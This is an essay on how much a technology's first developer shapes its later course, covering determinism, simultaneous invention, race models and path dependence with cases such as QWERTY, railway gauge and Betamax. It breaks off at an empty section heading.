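# How much the identity of a technology's first developer shapes its long-run course

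## What the question asks, and the two main answers

The first developer of a technology is the person, firm, laboratory or state that first makes it work. Historians, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much the first developer's identity matters. On one view, technologies arrive when the underlying knowledge is ready and take much the same form whoever builds them. The first developer gets the credit, and perhaps some money, but has little effect on what follows. On the opposing view, the people who build a technology make choices about it that later generations have to live with. The disagreement matters in practice today because some companies and governments argue that they should build advanced artificial intelligence before less careful rivals do, which only makes sense if the builder's identity has lasting effects.

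American organisations did much of the early work on water-cooled power reactors, the computer network that grew into the internet, and genetically modified crops. Would the reactors, networks and crops in use today be different if a Soviet ministry, a French state laboratory or some other company had developed these technologies first?

The first developer might change whether and when a technology appears, which design wins, or who controls it and under what rules, including who holds the patents, who may buy and what regulators demand. One of these can change without the others. If the Soviets had led, the first power reactor might have arrived in the same year with a different coolant, or with the same coolant and different export terms. "First" is also ambiguous, since one party may invent a technology, another publish it and a third put it to use.

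### Comparing with a history that did not happen

Each of these counterfactual claims compares what happened with what would have happened if someone else had been first, or if the first developer had never existed. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) provides useful terms for such comparisons. It divides the value of a state of affairs into significance, which is its average value per unit of time, and persistence, which is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much of that value depends on a particular agent's decision.

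An invented case shows why the last step matters. Suppose a firm's design stays standard for fifty years, but without the firm a rival would have introduced the same design five years later. The firm is then responsible for only five of the fifty years. If the rival would instead have introduced a different design that lasted just as long, the firm is responsible for all fifty. So a first developer has long-run influence only if it makes a difference at the start and that difference lasts. A design's long life is weak evidence of this on its own, because everyone may have picked the same design anyway.

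The answer also depends on the comparison. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) takes up the standard argument that the history of steam power would have been only marginally different without James Watt. He thinks whether Watt mattered is the wrong question. He would ask whether non-Western cultures would eventually have made a light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. He sees chance in whether knowledge of nature emerges, whether anyone turns it into a working technique, and whether the economy then selects that technique.

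Mokyr argues for a good deal of contingency, but most of it does not support the view that it matters which firm or country comes first. Two rivals drawing on the same science share the background knowledge, so they can differ mostly in the later steps, above all selection, where he thinks the preferences and biases of an economy come in. He also admits that in any such case a historian may be able to identify the point where history branched, but cannot be very specific about where the other branch would have led.

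### The determinist answer

Technological determinism is the view that technologies appear and take their form largely regardless of who develops them, and that they shape society more than it shapes them. The classic modern statement is *Do Machines Make History?* by the economist Heilbroner (1967). He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He split the remark into two claims, that technology moves through a fixed sequence and that each stage imposes a pattern on society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reprinted the essay and credited it with renewing the debate among historians of technology.

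Heilbroner believed that technical progress follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. Advances are mostly incremental: nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Scientists can usually make sensible general predictions about what will be possible decades ahead.

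Behind these he saw two constraints. Builders cannot get far ahead of existing knowledge, and they cannot get ahead of what industry can make. A useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting piston to cylinder. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone put steam to work in a mill, but without an industry around him, being first made no difference to production.

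Heilbroner said that he knew of no empirical studies of the matter and that his evidence made the idea plausible without proving it. The idea also concerns broad stages of technology, so the determinist case is fairly strong on timing but hardly addresses design. In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Gilfillan argued that inventions serving one purpose arrive in clusters, so something must be causing them. But his list also shows how many designs can be available at once, and the theory doesn't predict which will be adopted.

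The answer on control is mixed. Heilbroner argued that a factory needs a certain kind of workforce and supervision whoever owns it, and he noted that Soviet socialism had much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He predicted technicians and bureaucrats for the computer age, but declined to say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

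His most relevant example is one he gives as a qualification. The French first introduced the system of interchangeable parts, and the English then did so independently, but it took root in neither country. It succeeded in the United States, mainly because of government support, high labour costs and the absence of guild traditions. If that is right, the first developers had little lasting influence, and the surrounding society decided the outcome.

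### Politics in the design

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner defended nearly the opposite emphasis, arguing that a design can settle a political issue in a community as surely as a law can. Much depends on the choices made when a technology is introduced, because the range of choice is widest then. Those early decisions later become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". This argument is the main theoretical support for what can be called the developer-values account, the view that the aims and institutions of those who build a technology leave a lasting mark on it.

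Winner's most famous example, and his weakest, is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred of them. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner argued that Moses chose the height to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who normally travelled by public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach.

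Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, reexamined the evidence. Caro's account of Moses's motive rests on two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, almost half a century after the event. American parkways routinely barred buses and trucks, and Joerges found only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Long Island also had a railway and ordinary roads that provided other routes to the beaches. Winner nevertheless returned to the story in the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, citing Koppelman again.

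Joerges relies partly on letters from engineers and road specialists, and he grants that Moses may have had discriminatory aims. His objection still has force, because if any parks commissioner would have kept buses off the parkways, Moses's aims made little difference. Part of Winner's argument survives, because a later commissioner can repeal a bus ban much faster than raise two hundred bridges.

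Another of Winner's cases holds up better. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II was fighting the iron moulders' union at his reaper works in Chicago. He installed new moulding machines that unskilled men could run, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick gave them up after three years, by which time he had broken the union. His purpose clearly drove the choice of machine, and the effect on the union outlasted the machines. But Winner gives no reason to think that McCormick altered the later course of moulding machinery.

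Winner also argued, pointing the other way, that some technologies demand a particular political arrangement whoever owns them. He wrote that the atomic bomb requires a rigid and centralised chain of command under any kind of regime. If so, that requirement does not depend on which country built the bomb first.

### The bicycle and its users

Sociologists raised a separate challenge to determinism. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), Pinch and Bijker proposed studying machines the way a new school was studying science. That school followed a rule of symmetry, which required explaining accepted and rejected beliefs by the same kinds of cause and never treating truth as the explanation. Applied to machines, the rule means that a historian may not explain a design's success simply by saying it was the best.

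Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard machine was the high-wheeled Ordinary, and *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists some of the groups that attached a meaning to it: producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who disliked cycling. These groups wanted different things from the machine, so they disagreed about what was wrong with it.

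The air-filled tyre shows how such a disagreement ends. This account comes from *The Social Construction*, a teaching outline from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. John Boyd Dunlop thought the tyre was the best cure for vibration. Few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sport cyclists did not care about vibration. It won over the groups that mattered when it turned out to be faster. After 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted as parts of a bicycle. Pinch and Bijker call this process, in which a design becomes settled, "closure". In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman conclude that technical facts leave room for several designs, so whichever one results, "it could have been different".

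This is an argument against determinism, but it gives little support to the developer-values account. Dunlop's tyre succeeded because users wanted it for a reason of their own, which had little to do with his purpose. A determinist can also draw some support from the story, because speed is a measurable advantage, and racers in another country with another inventor would presumably have wanted it too.

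### Why both sides can be right

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Allan Dafoe distinguished several claims that are often grouped together as determinism. Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on this debate and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. "Technological politics" is Winner's idea that people can pursue political goals through design. "Technological momentum" means that an established system has inertia from sunk costs, as with American cities laid out for cars. Another claim emphasises unintended consequences. The most ambitious is that large regularities, such as the steady growth in the speed of transport or the density of transistors, seem to continue whatever particular people decide.

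These have very different implications for a first developer. Technological politics gives it influence, and momentum makes that influence last. Unintended consequences allow it influence that has little to do with its aims. Only the claim about large regularities implies that it is replaceable. Calling technology "determined" therefore doesn't settle whether the first developer matters.

Dafoe also argues that scholars' conclusions vary with the scale at which they work. Those who study particular decisions up close tend to conclude that people and ideas shaped the result, while those who study centuries tend to conclude that they did not. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some find that wind makes waves, others that thrown rocks do, and another that the water rises whenever the Moon is overhead. All of them are right, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the last finding merely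 because nobody yet knows how the Moon raises the water. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism behind the long-run pattern in history.

As a defender of first developers might argue, small events can matter even if large forces set the broad course. But the question here falls between those two scales, since it concerns decades, a family of designs and a body of rules. Small early choices matter over that range only if something makes their effects last. Dafoe suspects that scholars overstate how often this happens, because costs and benefits usually favoured the path that won. He also said in the same interview, however, that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the character of key individuals, and he gave the character of DeepMind's leaders as one reason for working there.

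### Values are not the only thing a developer brings

Even if a historian shows that a technology would have turned out differently under another first developer, the developer's values may not be the reason. Its position (its laws, customers and enemies), its resources or its degree of secrecy can each alter the result by itself.

Winner's example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California worked on from the late 1940s. The machine cost more than $50,000, a price only large growers could justify, and the number of tomato growers fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973. Two scholars who studied the case concluded that the developers had no wish to concentrate the industry. Winner blames a research system that had favoured large agricultural businesses for decades. Engineers with kinder motives might well have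 built the same harvester in that system.

Similarly, a developer that hides its methods may lengthen its lead, whether it is generous or predatory. The lead is the time until someone else succeeds, independently or by copying.

We can separate these influences by imagining a replacement with the same position and resources but different aims. Joerges in effect does this with Moses by putting any other parks commissioner in his place. For McCormick, we would ask whether another factory owner with the same money and the same strike would have bought the machines. History seldom offers a clean test. A Soviet ministry and an American company, for example, differ in their aims, budgets, laws and enemies all at once. Two American companies with similar investors and the same regulators differ in far fewer ways, so which of them develops a technology first may matter less.

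## Whether someone else would have built it, and how soon

If a rival would soon have built the same thing, a first developer's choices matter only until the rival arrives, unless something makes them last. The race to patent the telephone was close, with Alexander Graham Bell filing on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), Bell's company then fought Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, until the dispute ended in Bell's favour in 1879. Without Bell, the telephone would have appeared at about the same time, but Western Union would probably have controlled it.

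### Lists of simultaneous inventions

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. Kevin Kelly collected similar cases for a popular audience in *What Technology Wants* (2010). The legal scholar Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that in surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies, two or more independent teams reached almost all of them at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often began with an accident or a botched experiment.

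Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of independent discoveries can't show how common such discoveries are, because the people who compile the lists go looking for examples. Clancy writes *New Things Under the Sun*, a running review of academic research on innovation.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave independent discoveries of the same thing their usual name, "multiples". In a 1961 paper quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that it is the ones made only once that need explaining. His claim is hard to refute because others stop looking once someone publishes, so a discovery with a single author may have had a rival who gave up.

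Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, qualified the claim that discoveries are inevitable. Historians can count the people who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. So nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given period. He warned that if funders reduce the number of people working on a problem to avoid duplication, "the discovery may become anything but inevitable".

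### What counts as the same invention

If any electric light bulb counts as the same invention, it has at least three inventors: Thomas Edison in the United States, Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander Lodygin in Russia. There may be no duplicates if the bulbs must share a filament, a manufacturing method and a set of patent claims. A loose definition inflates the count by ignoring the differences that a first developer might make. For example, if one country builds a water-cooled reactor and another builds a gas-cooled one, a list of duplicate inventions would count both as "the power reactor" and treat either country as replaceable.

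Critics attacked the 1922 list for this kind of imprecision, and Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, thinks their attacks may have held back research on the subject. In his own method, when many later authors cite the same two papers side by side, he infers that they credit both with the same discovery. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he describes four measures of how closely the papers in a pair match: how often authors cite them together, how similar the texts are, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. Anyone using the data can choose how close a match to require.

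In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) applied a looser test to more than 40 million articles, counting papers as multiple discoveries if each independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They read the results as support for Merton, but the test is generous, because two quite different methods can replace the same old one. They also found that the multiples were not independent of one another.

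### How often it happens

Clancy collects studies of how often researchers pursue the same result, measured across a whole population of research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, that implies a roughly 2.5% chance of being beaten on each project. Structural biologists deposit protein models in a shared databank before publishing, which lets researchers see when two teams have been working on closely related proteins. That happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

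The rate of duplicate invention is far lower in patent data. Until 2013 the US patent office held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed substantively the same invention. Even if all 1,329 decisions in these proceedings from 1998 to 2014 involved true duplicates, they affected only about 0.02% of successful applications.

Clancy then supposes that a researcher drops an idea and that the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2–3% a year. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is then 54–67%. He therefore thinks most papers and patents, if erased, would not reappear within two decades.

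Someone else is more likely to find an important idea, because more people pursue it. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that two teams solved at the same time received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that it goes unfound for twenty years is 12%. The 10% is Clancy's illustration, but the direction of the effect is well supported. He thinks the ideas most at risk of going unfound are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

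### A model of the race

A simple model turns rates like these into leads and delays. Suppose *n* teams work independently on one technology and each succeeds at the same rate *r* per year, however long it has been trying. The wait for the first success then averages 1/(*nr*) years. After that, *n* − 1 teams are still trying, so the first team's lead over the second averages 1/((*n* − 1)*r*) years.

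Now remove one team, chosen before the race begins. The first success now takes 1/((*n* − 1)*r*) years on average instead of 1/(*nr*), and the difference is the delay:

1/((*n* − 1)*r*) − 1/(*nr*) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.2 a year, the averages in years are:

| Teams | Wait for first success | Lead | Delay if one team is removed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
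| 10 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

With five teams, removing one delays the technology by an average of 0.25 years, a fifth of the winner's average lead, because that team would have won only one race in five and its absence changes nothing in the other four. Historians usually ask what would have happened without the team that actually won. In that case the delay is the whole lead, 1.25 years on average. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to enter a race, since it does not know whether it will win.

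The length of a lead also varies widely around the average. In the five-team race, about one lead in five lasts longer than two years, and about one in twenty-five lasts longer than four.

Clancy's 2–3% a year is roughly the combined rate at which everyone else would come up with an ordinary idea. It implies an average lead of 33 to 50 years, while his 10% implies about ten. The four rivals in the five-team example have a combined rate of 0.8 a year, so the example describes a crowded race and would be a poor guide to an obscure topic.

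### Where the model fails

Real teams are not independent, because they read the same journals and often wait for the same missing result. Once it appears, they may finish close together, which shortens the lead. But if the removed team published results that the others relied on, its absence slows them all.

A first developer's observed lead may be much shorter or much longer than the time an independent team would have needed, because the first success affects what rivals do. They learn that the technology can be built, and they may buy it, take it apart or steal the plans, as Soviet intelligence did with the American atomic bomb. A patent can lengthen the lead by giving rivals a reason to stop.

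Teams are rarely equal either. Suppose one of five teams succeeds at a rate of 0.6 a year and the other four at 0.1 each. The combined rate is still 1, so the first success takes a year on average. But removing the strong team in advance delays it by a year and a half, six times the delay in the equal race. Merton similarly thought that others would eventually rediscover what a scientific genius found, but that it would take a considerable number of them.

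The formula fails with a single team because it divides by zero. Some projects are so expensive that only one state is able or willing to pay for them. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so. For such projects, the delay depends on when a second state has both the money and the motive, which the model leaves out.

The model also assumes that a technology arrives when someone first makes it work, but the first party to succeed may have no influence. Two groups invented public-key cryptography, and the first kept its work secret. Merton noted that scientists have often published a finding that others overlooked until someone rediscovered it. He concluded that duplicate discoveries are not wasted, because each one gives the finding another chance to be noticed.

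### The trunk and the branches

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy considers what form technologies take as well as when they appear. He borrows a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that if the history of life were rewound and run again, the result would be radically different. Clancy applies the experiment to technology and concludes that path dependence, the dependence of later outcomes on early events, is strong but limited. He thinks a rerun could greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but the major paradigms would probably appear eventually.

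He has three main reasons for expecting strong path dependence. First, when outside events have separated groups of researchers, their work has diverged noticeably. Second, technologies are largely combinations of earlier ones, and there are far more combinations than anyone can try. A hundred components, for example, yield 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Third, a few of the options that inventors do find get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract most of the later effort.

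But the number of possible combinations may not matter if only a few are useful. Researchers can reach the same regularities of nature by many routes, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead and skip much of what won't work.

The best evidence on what happens when researchers are separated comes from wars. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85%. Economists who compared the titles of papers found that the two sides' topics moved further apart each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet scientists had worked on such problems extensively.

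It is less clear how much this divergence mattered. Clancy points out that when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematicians joined the wider community, neither the total number of papers nor the citations to them changed much. These cases also come from academic science, where a research topic can survive without customers. They support the claim that details vary, but they are weaker evidence that two versions of a commercial technology would have stayed different.

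### Evidence from before industry

Comparing societies that developed apart also shows how far technology can diverge. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, who writes on Substack as criticalmaas, argues that such cases deserve more weight than they get. Navigators in the Marshall Islands relied on charts made of sticks, and Cahokia, a city in pre-Columbian North America, had a complex hierarchical society without writing. Maas considers several grounds for the common objection that such societies were not "real" technological civilisations, and finds none of them sound. If civilisations are defined as societies that had certain technologies, the claim that all civilisations converged on those technologies is circular.

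He also warns that the surviving record is biased. In the second century the Kushan rulers built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but the towers later burned down. A historian who judges by what still stands will underestimate how many different things people built.

Heilbroner, the economist who revived the determinist view, gives the strongest reply. In a later essay that Maas quotes, he accepted that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent, and said that it becomes easier to explain once "an economic force field guides its applications and consequences". Firms that must make a profit have less freedom to keep an unusual technique than a society that doesn't have to. On this view, premodern divergence is real but is weak evidence about the present.

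Maas answers that premodern societies were never static, and that their slower pace can make the effects of a single invention easier to isolate. He adds that scholars still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution (candidates include cheap coal, printing and a culture of improvement), so nobody can say which earlier technologies were dead ends. These are good reasons to keep considering premodern cases, but they don't answer Heilbroner's point about competition. Maas says competition can play a large role and leaves it for later essays.

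Maas's examples show that people can meet similar needs with very different techniques, but many of the societies he describes had little or no contact with one another. The rivals who might replace a modern first developer usually share its science and compete for the same customers or against the same enemies, so they have much less room to differ. The wartime evidence suggests that industrial societies also develop different technology when they stop reading each other's work, so a rival that worked in isolation is the most likely to have built something different.

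## How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

Even if a rival would have built something different, the first developer's identity matters decades later only if something keeps its design in place once people can choose another. Economists have studied this persistence since the early 1980s, mostly under the name "path dependence". They have a fairly precise account of when an early accident can last, but they disagree about how often it does.

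### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Nobody owns either technology or can manipulate its price. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter arrives when their old equipment wears out, chooses whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment, and keeps it. An outside observer knows everyone's preferences and payoffs but not the order of arrival, so the type of each new adopter seems as random as a coin toss.

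In a simplified model, each adopter gains an extra payoff *t* from the technology they prefer, and each previous adopter of a technology adds *r* to its payoff. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if A leads by more than *t*/*r* adopters.

The economic historian Puffert adapts Arthur's numbers in the survey *Path Dependence*. The first adopter gets 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, and every ten previous adopters of a technology add 1 to its payoff. The difference in taste, *t*, is therefore 2, the gain per previous adopter, *r*, is 0.1, and the threshold is a lead of 20. If A has 80 adopters and B has fewer than 60, everyone who arrives from then on chooses A and lengthens its lead, which is called lock-in. One technology is certain to cross the threshold eventually, but an observer who knows all the tastes and payoffs can't predict which one. With these numbers,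 crossing it takes about 440 adopters on average.

Early accidents have no lasting effect on market shares if payoffs do not rise with adoption. Under constant returns (*r* is zero), everyone chooses the technology they prefer. The gap in adopters between the two technologies fluctuates, but it grows more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions it is typically about 100, so A's share is within about half a percentage point of 50%. Under diminishing returns, each adoption makes the technology less attractive to the next person. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If A gets too far ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, and the gap narrows.

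This model can represent a first developer's advantage as a head start. If A has ten adopters before B reaches the market, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 74%. Lasting conditions also affect the odds. Even without a head start, A wins about two times in three if the people who prefer B care only half as much about the difference as the people who prefer A. The model assumes that payoffs keep rising. Arthur notes that if the gains from experience run out at different levels for the two technologies, both may survive.

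### Where the advantage comes from

Payoffs rise with adoption for several reasons. Engineers learn from a design in use and improve the next version, as they did with supersonic aircraft. The economist Robin Cowan later attributed the dominance of one kind of nuclear reactor partly to such learning. Users may also benefit directly from one another, as telephone subscribers do. Workers train on the common machine, other firms make equipment that fits it, and regulators write rules with it in mind.

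Railway track shows how long a choice can last when equipment has to fit together. George Stephenson, the British engineer, had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for early railways elsewhere. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it. None of the original equipment is still in service, but each replacement has had to fit the track or wheels already in use. A shared gauge also lets railways run trains onto their neighbours' lines.

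Railway gauge is one of the better cases for the importance of a first developer's identity. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert thinks the world's railways would have developed differently if they had won. Many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but not enough to justify the cost of conversion. Stephenson's influence had little to do with his values, however, because he just kept using the gauge he knew.

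Regulation can protect a design after its original advantages have gone. British railways still hauled small, outdated coal wagons in the mid-twentieth century, although larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%, according to research by the historian Scott that Puffert summarises. Collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Van Vleck has defended them as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from this.

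### What a head start is worth

The Pólya urn is a simpler model of the same process. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Drawing a red ball makes the next draw more likely to be red.

Suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same color. Red's share of the balls eventually settles down, and it is equally likely to settle at any level. In the first four draws, for example, the chance of drawing red, red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. The chance of blue, red, red, red is also 1/20, from 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5. The other two orders with exactly three reds have the same probability, so the chance of three reds is 4/20, or one in five. The chances of zero, one, two and four reds are also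 one in five each. For any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely.

If the urn instead starts with two red balls and one blue, the same contents it has after a first draw of red, red's long-run share averages 2/3. The chance that this share ends up below some level *x* is *x*², so red finishes with less than half in one run out of four and with less than 10% in one run out of a hundred.

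The same extra ball has a much smaller effect if it is added late. In an urn with ten balls of each colour, adding one red raises red's average share from 50% to 52% and its chance of a majority to 59%. This supports Winner's claim that the range of choice is widest when a technology is new. But the balls differ only in colour, so the urn leaves out any real advantage one technology has over another.

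### Early events and the long run

The social scientist Scott Page objects that people use "path dependence" for two different things. In *Path Dependence* (2006), he calls a process outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before, and equilibrium-dependent if the long-run pattern does. He illustrates the difference with the westward expansion of the United States. Whether farmers, trappers or gold-seekers went first affected which regions filled up in the early 1850s, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike.

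If the urn's rule changes so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, early draws still affect the next few, but the urn always ends up half red and half blue.

Page also uses a standard theorem about random processes that makes it harder to claim that history matters forever. If a process has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route, however unlikely, from any state to any other, its long-run pattern doesn't depend on where it began. Anyone who claims that a first developer has a permanent influence therefore has to say which condition fails. Arthur's model fails the last one, because no route leads back once a technology has crossed the threshold. Real technologies may have a route back that nobody takes for a century, which is long enough for the first developer's influence to matter for most purposes.

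Page adds that increasing returns do not guarantee path dependence, because one option's returns may rise so much faster than the others' that it wins every time. He and Arthur disagree about whether this was true of petrol cars. Arthur thinks that steam cars might have proved better if engineers had developed them as far, and that petrol got ahead between 1896 and 1898 because one or two petrol models were temporarily superior. Page notes that electric cars outsold petrol cars at first, but he expects that petrol would win almost every rerun of history, because drivers could carry it in a can and most Americans lived in the countryside, where there was little electricity.

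Page's explanation is more convincing for the United States, because he names an advantage that would have favoured petrol whoever built the first good engine. It is harder to say what steam or electric cars would be like after a century of equal investment. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the most persistent critics of path dependence among economists, say that such claims can be neither proved nor refuted.

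### The typewriter keyboard

The case of the QWERTY keyboard made path dependence famous. The economic historian Paul David told its story in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. David calls him the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter, so QWERTY's success didn't depend on Sholes being first. Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the metal type bars from jamming. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

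QWERTY's position was still not secure at the start of the 1880s, when only about 5,000 machines in the United States used it. Other companies made machines without type bars, so jamming was not a problem, and some of them used a layout called "Ideal". Its home row had ten letters that are enough to spell more than 70% of English words.

Touch typing began to entrench Remington's QWERTY layout in the late 1880s, because its teachers used that layout from the beginning. Typists wanted to learn the layout that employers already had, which gave employers more reason to buy machines with it. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without type bars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

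David concluded that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival keyboard layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported gain in output at about 74% and notes that Dvorak was then a Navy commander looking for ways to speed up the Navy's work. The federal government ran its own test in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

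In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. They considered the experiments David relied on dubious, and the ergonomic studies they preferred put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, told Puffert that the advantage was about 10%. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay went further and argued that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

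The dramatic claims for Dvorak's keyboard have not held up, and retraining the world's typists would probably not be worth the cost. But as Puffert points out, Liebowitz and Margolis did not answer David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that other manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, without showing that any did so in the years that mattered. It is still quite plausible that another layout would be standard today if the first touch-typing teachers had used another machine. That would be a lasting effect of an early event, though the economic loss would be fairly small.

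### How often lock-in does harm

In a second paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis sort cases of path dependence by whether anyone could have done better. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when two designs are equally good. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be a mistake, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, a better alternative was known and achievable, but people did not adopt it. They accept that the first two are common, but they think the third is rare and say that nobody has convincingly documented a case.

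In one of Brian Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adopters. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3. Each newcomer who looks only at current payoffs chooses A, although a hundred adopters would get 1,750 in total from B and only 1,450 from A. Liebowitz and Margolis's main objection is that avoidable mistakes like this give someone a chance to make money. If someone owned B, the owner could subsidise the early adopters and recover the cost from later ones. People who could see that B would become better might also choose it from the start.

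An owner can promote a better technology to prevent lock-in to a worse one, but this works only if somebody owns the better technology and can tell that it is better. Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns either one, which fits railway gauges much better than video recorders. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur also found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely, because buyers may choose a technology they expect to win.

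Sony's early lead in video recorders did not last. It began selling Betamax machines in 1975, and machines using the rival VHS format reached American shops in 1977. VHS cassettes were larger and played for longer, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. By 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. Liebowitz and Margolis say that VHS won because it suited customers better. Puffert accepts that playing time mattered, but he cites research showing that manufacturers and distributors also chose VHS because they saw others choosing it. Both may well be right. In Arthur's terms, Sony's head start was too short to take it past the threshold.

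The British coal wagons are the best candidate for third-degree path dependence. Puffert thinks they probably qualify, but he admits that Scott did not work out whether changing the law would have been worth the trouble.

A first developer can have a lasting influence even in first-degree path dependence, where the world ends up no worse off, and the choice of developer may still decide who gets the profits. Paul David said in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) that inefficiency had never been his main interest, and that he wanted economists to study processes whose outcomes keep depending on their past. But anyone who argues that the right developer must come first needs to show that the outcome would otherwise be worse. For a new technology, second-degree path dependence, where a choice proves worse only in hindsight, seems the most relevant,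 because the people choosing can't yet know which version will turn out better.

### Organisations and their founding period

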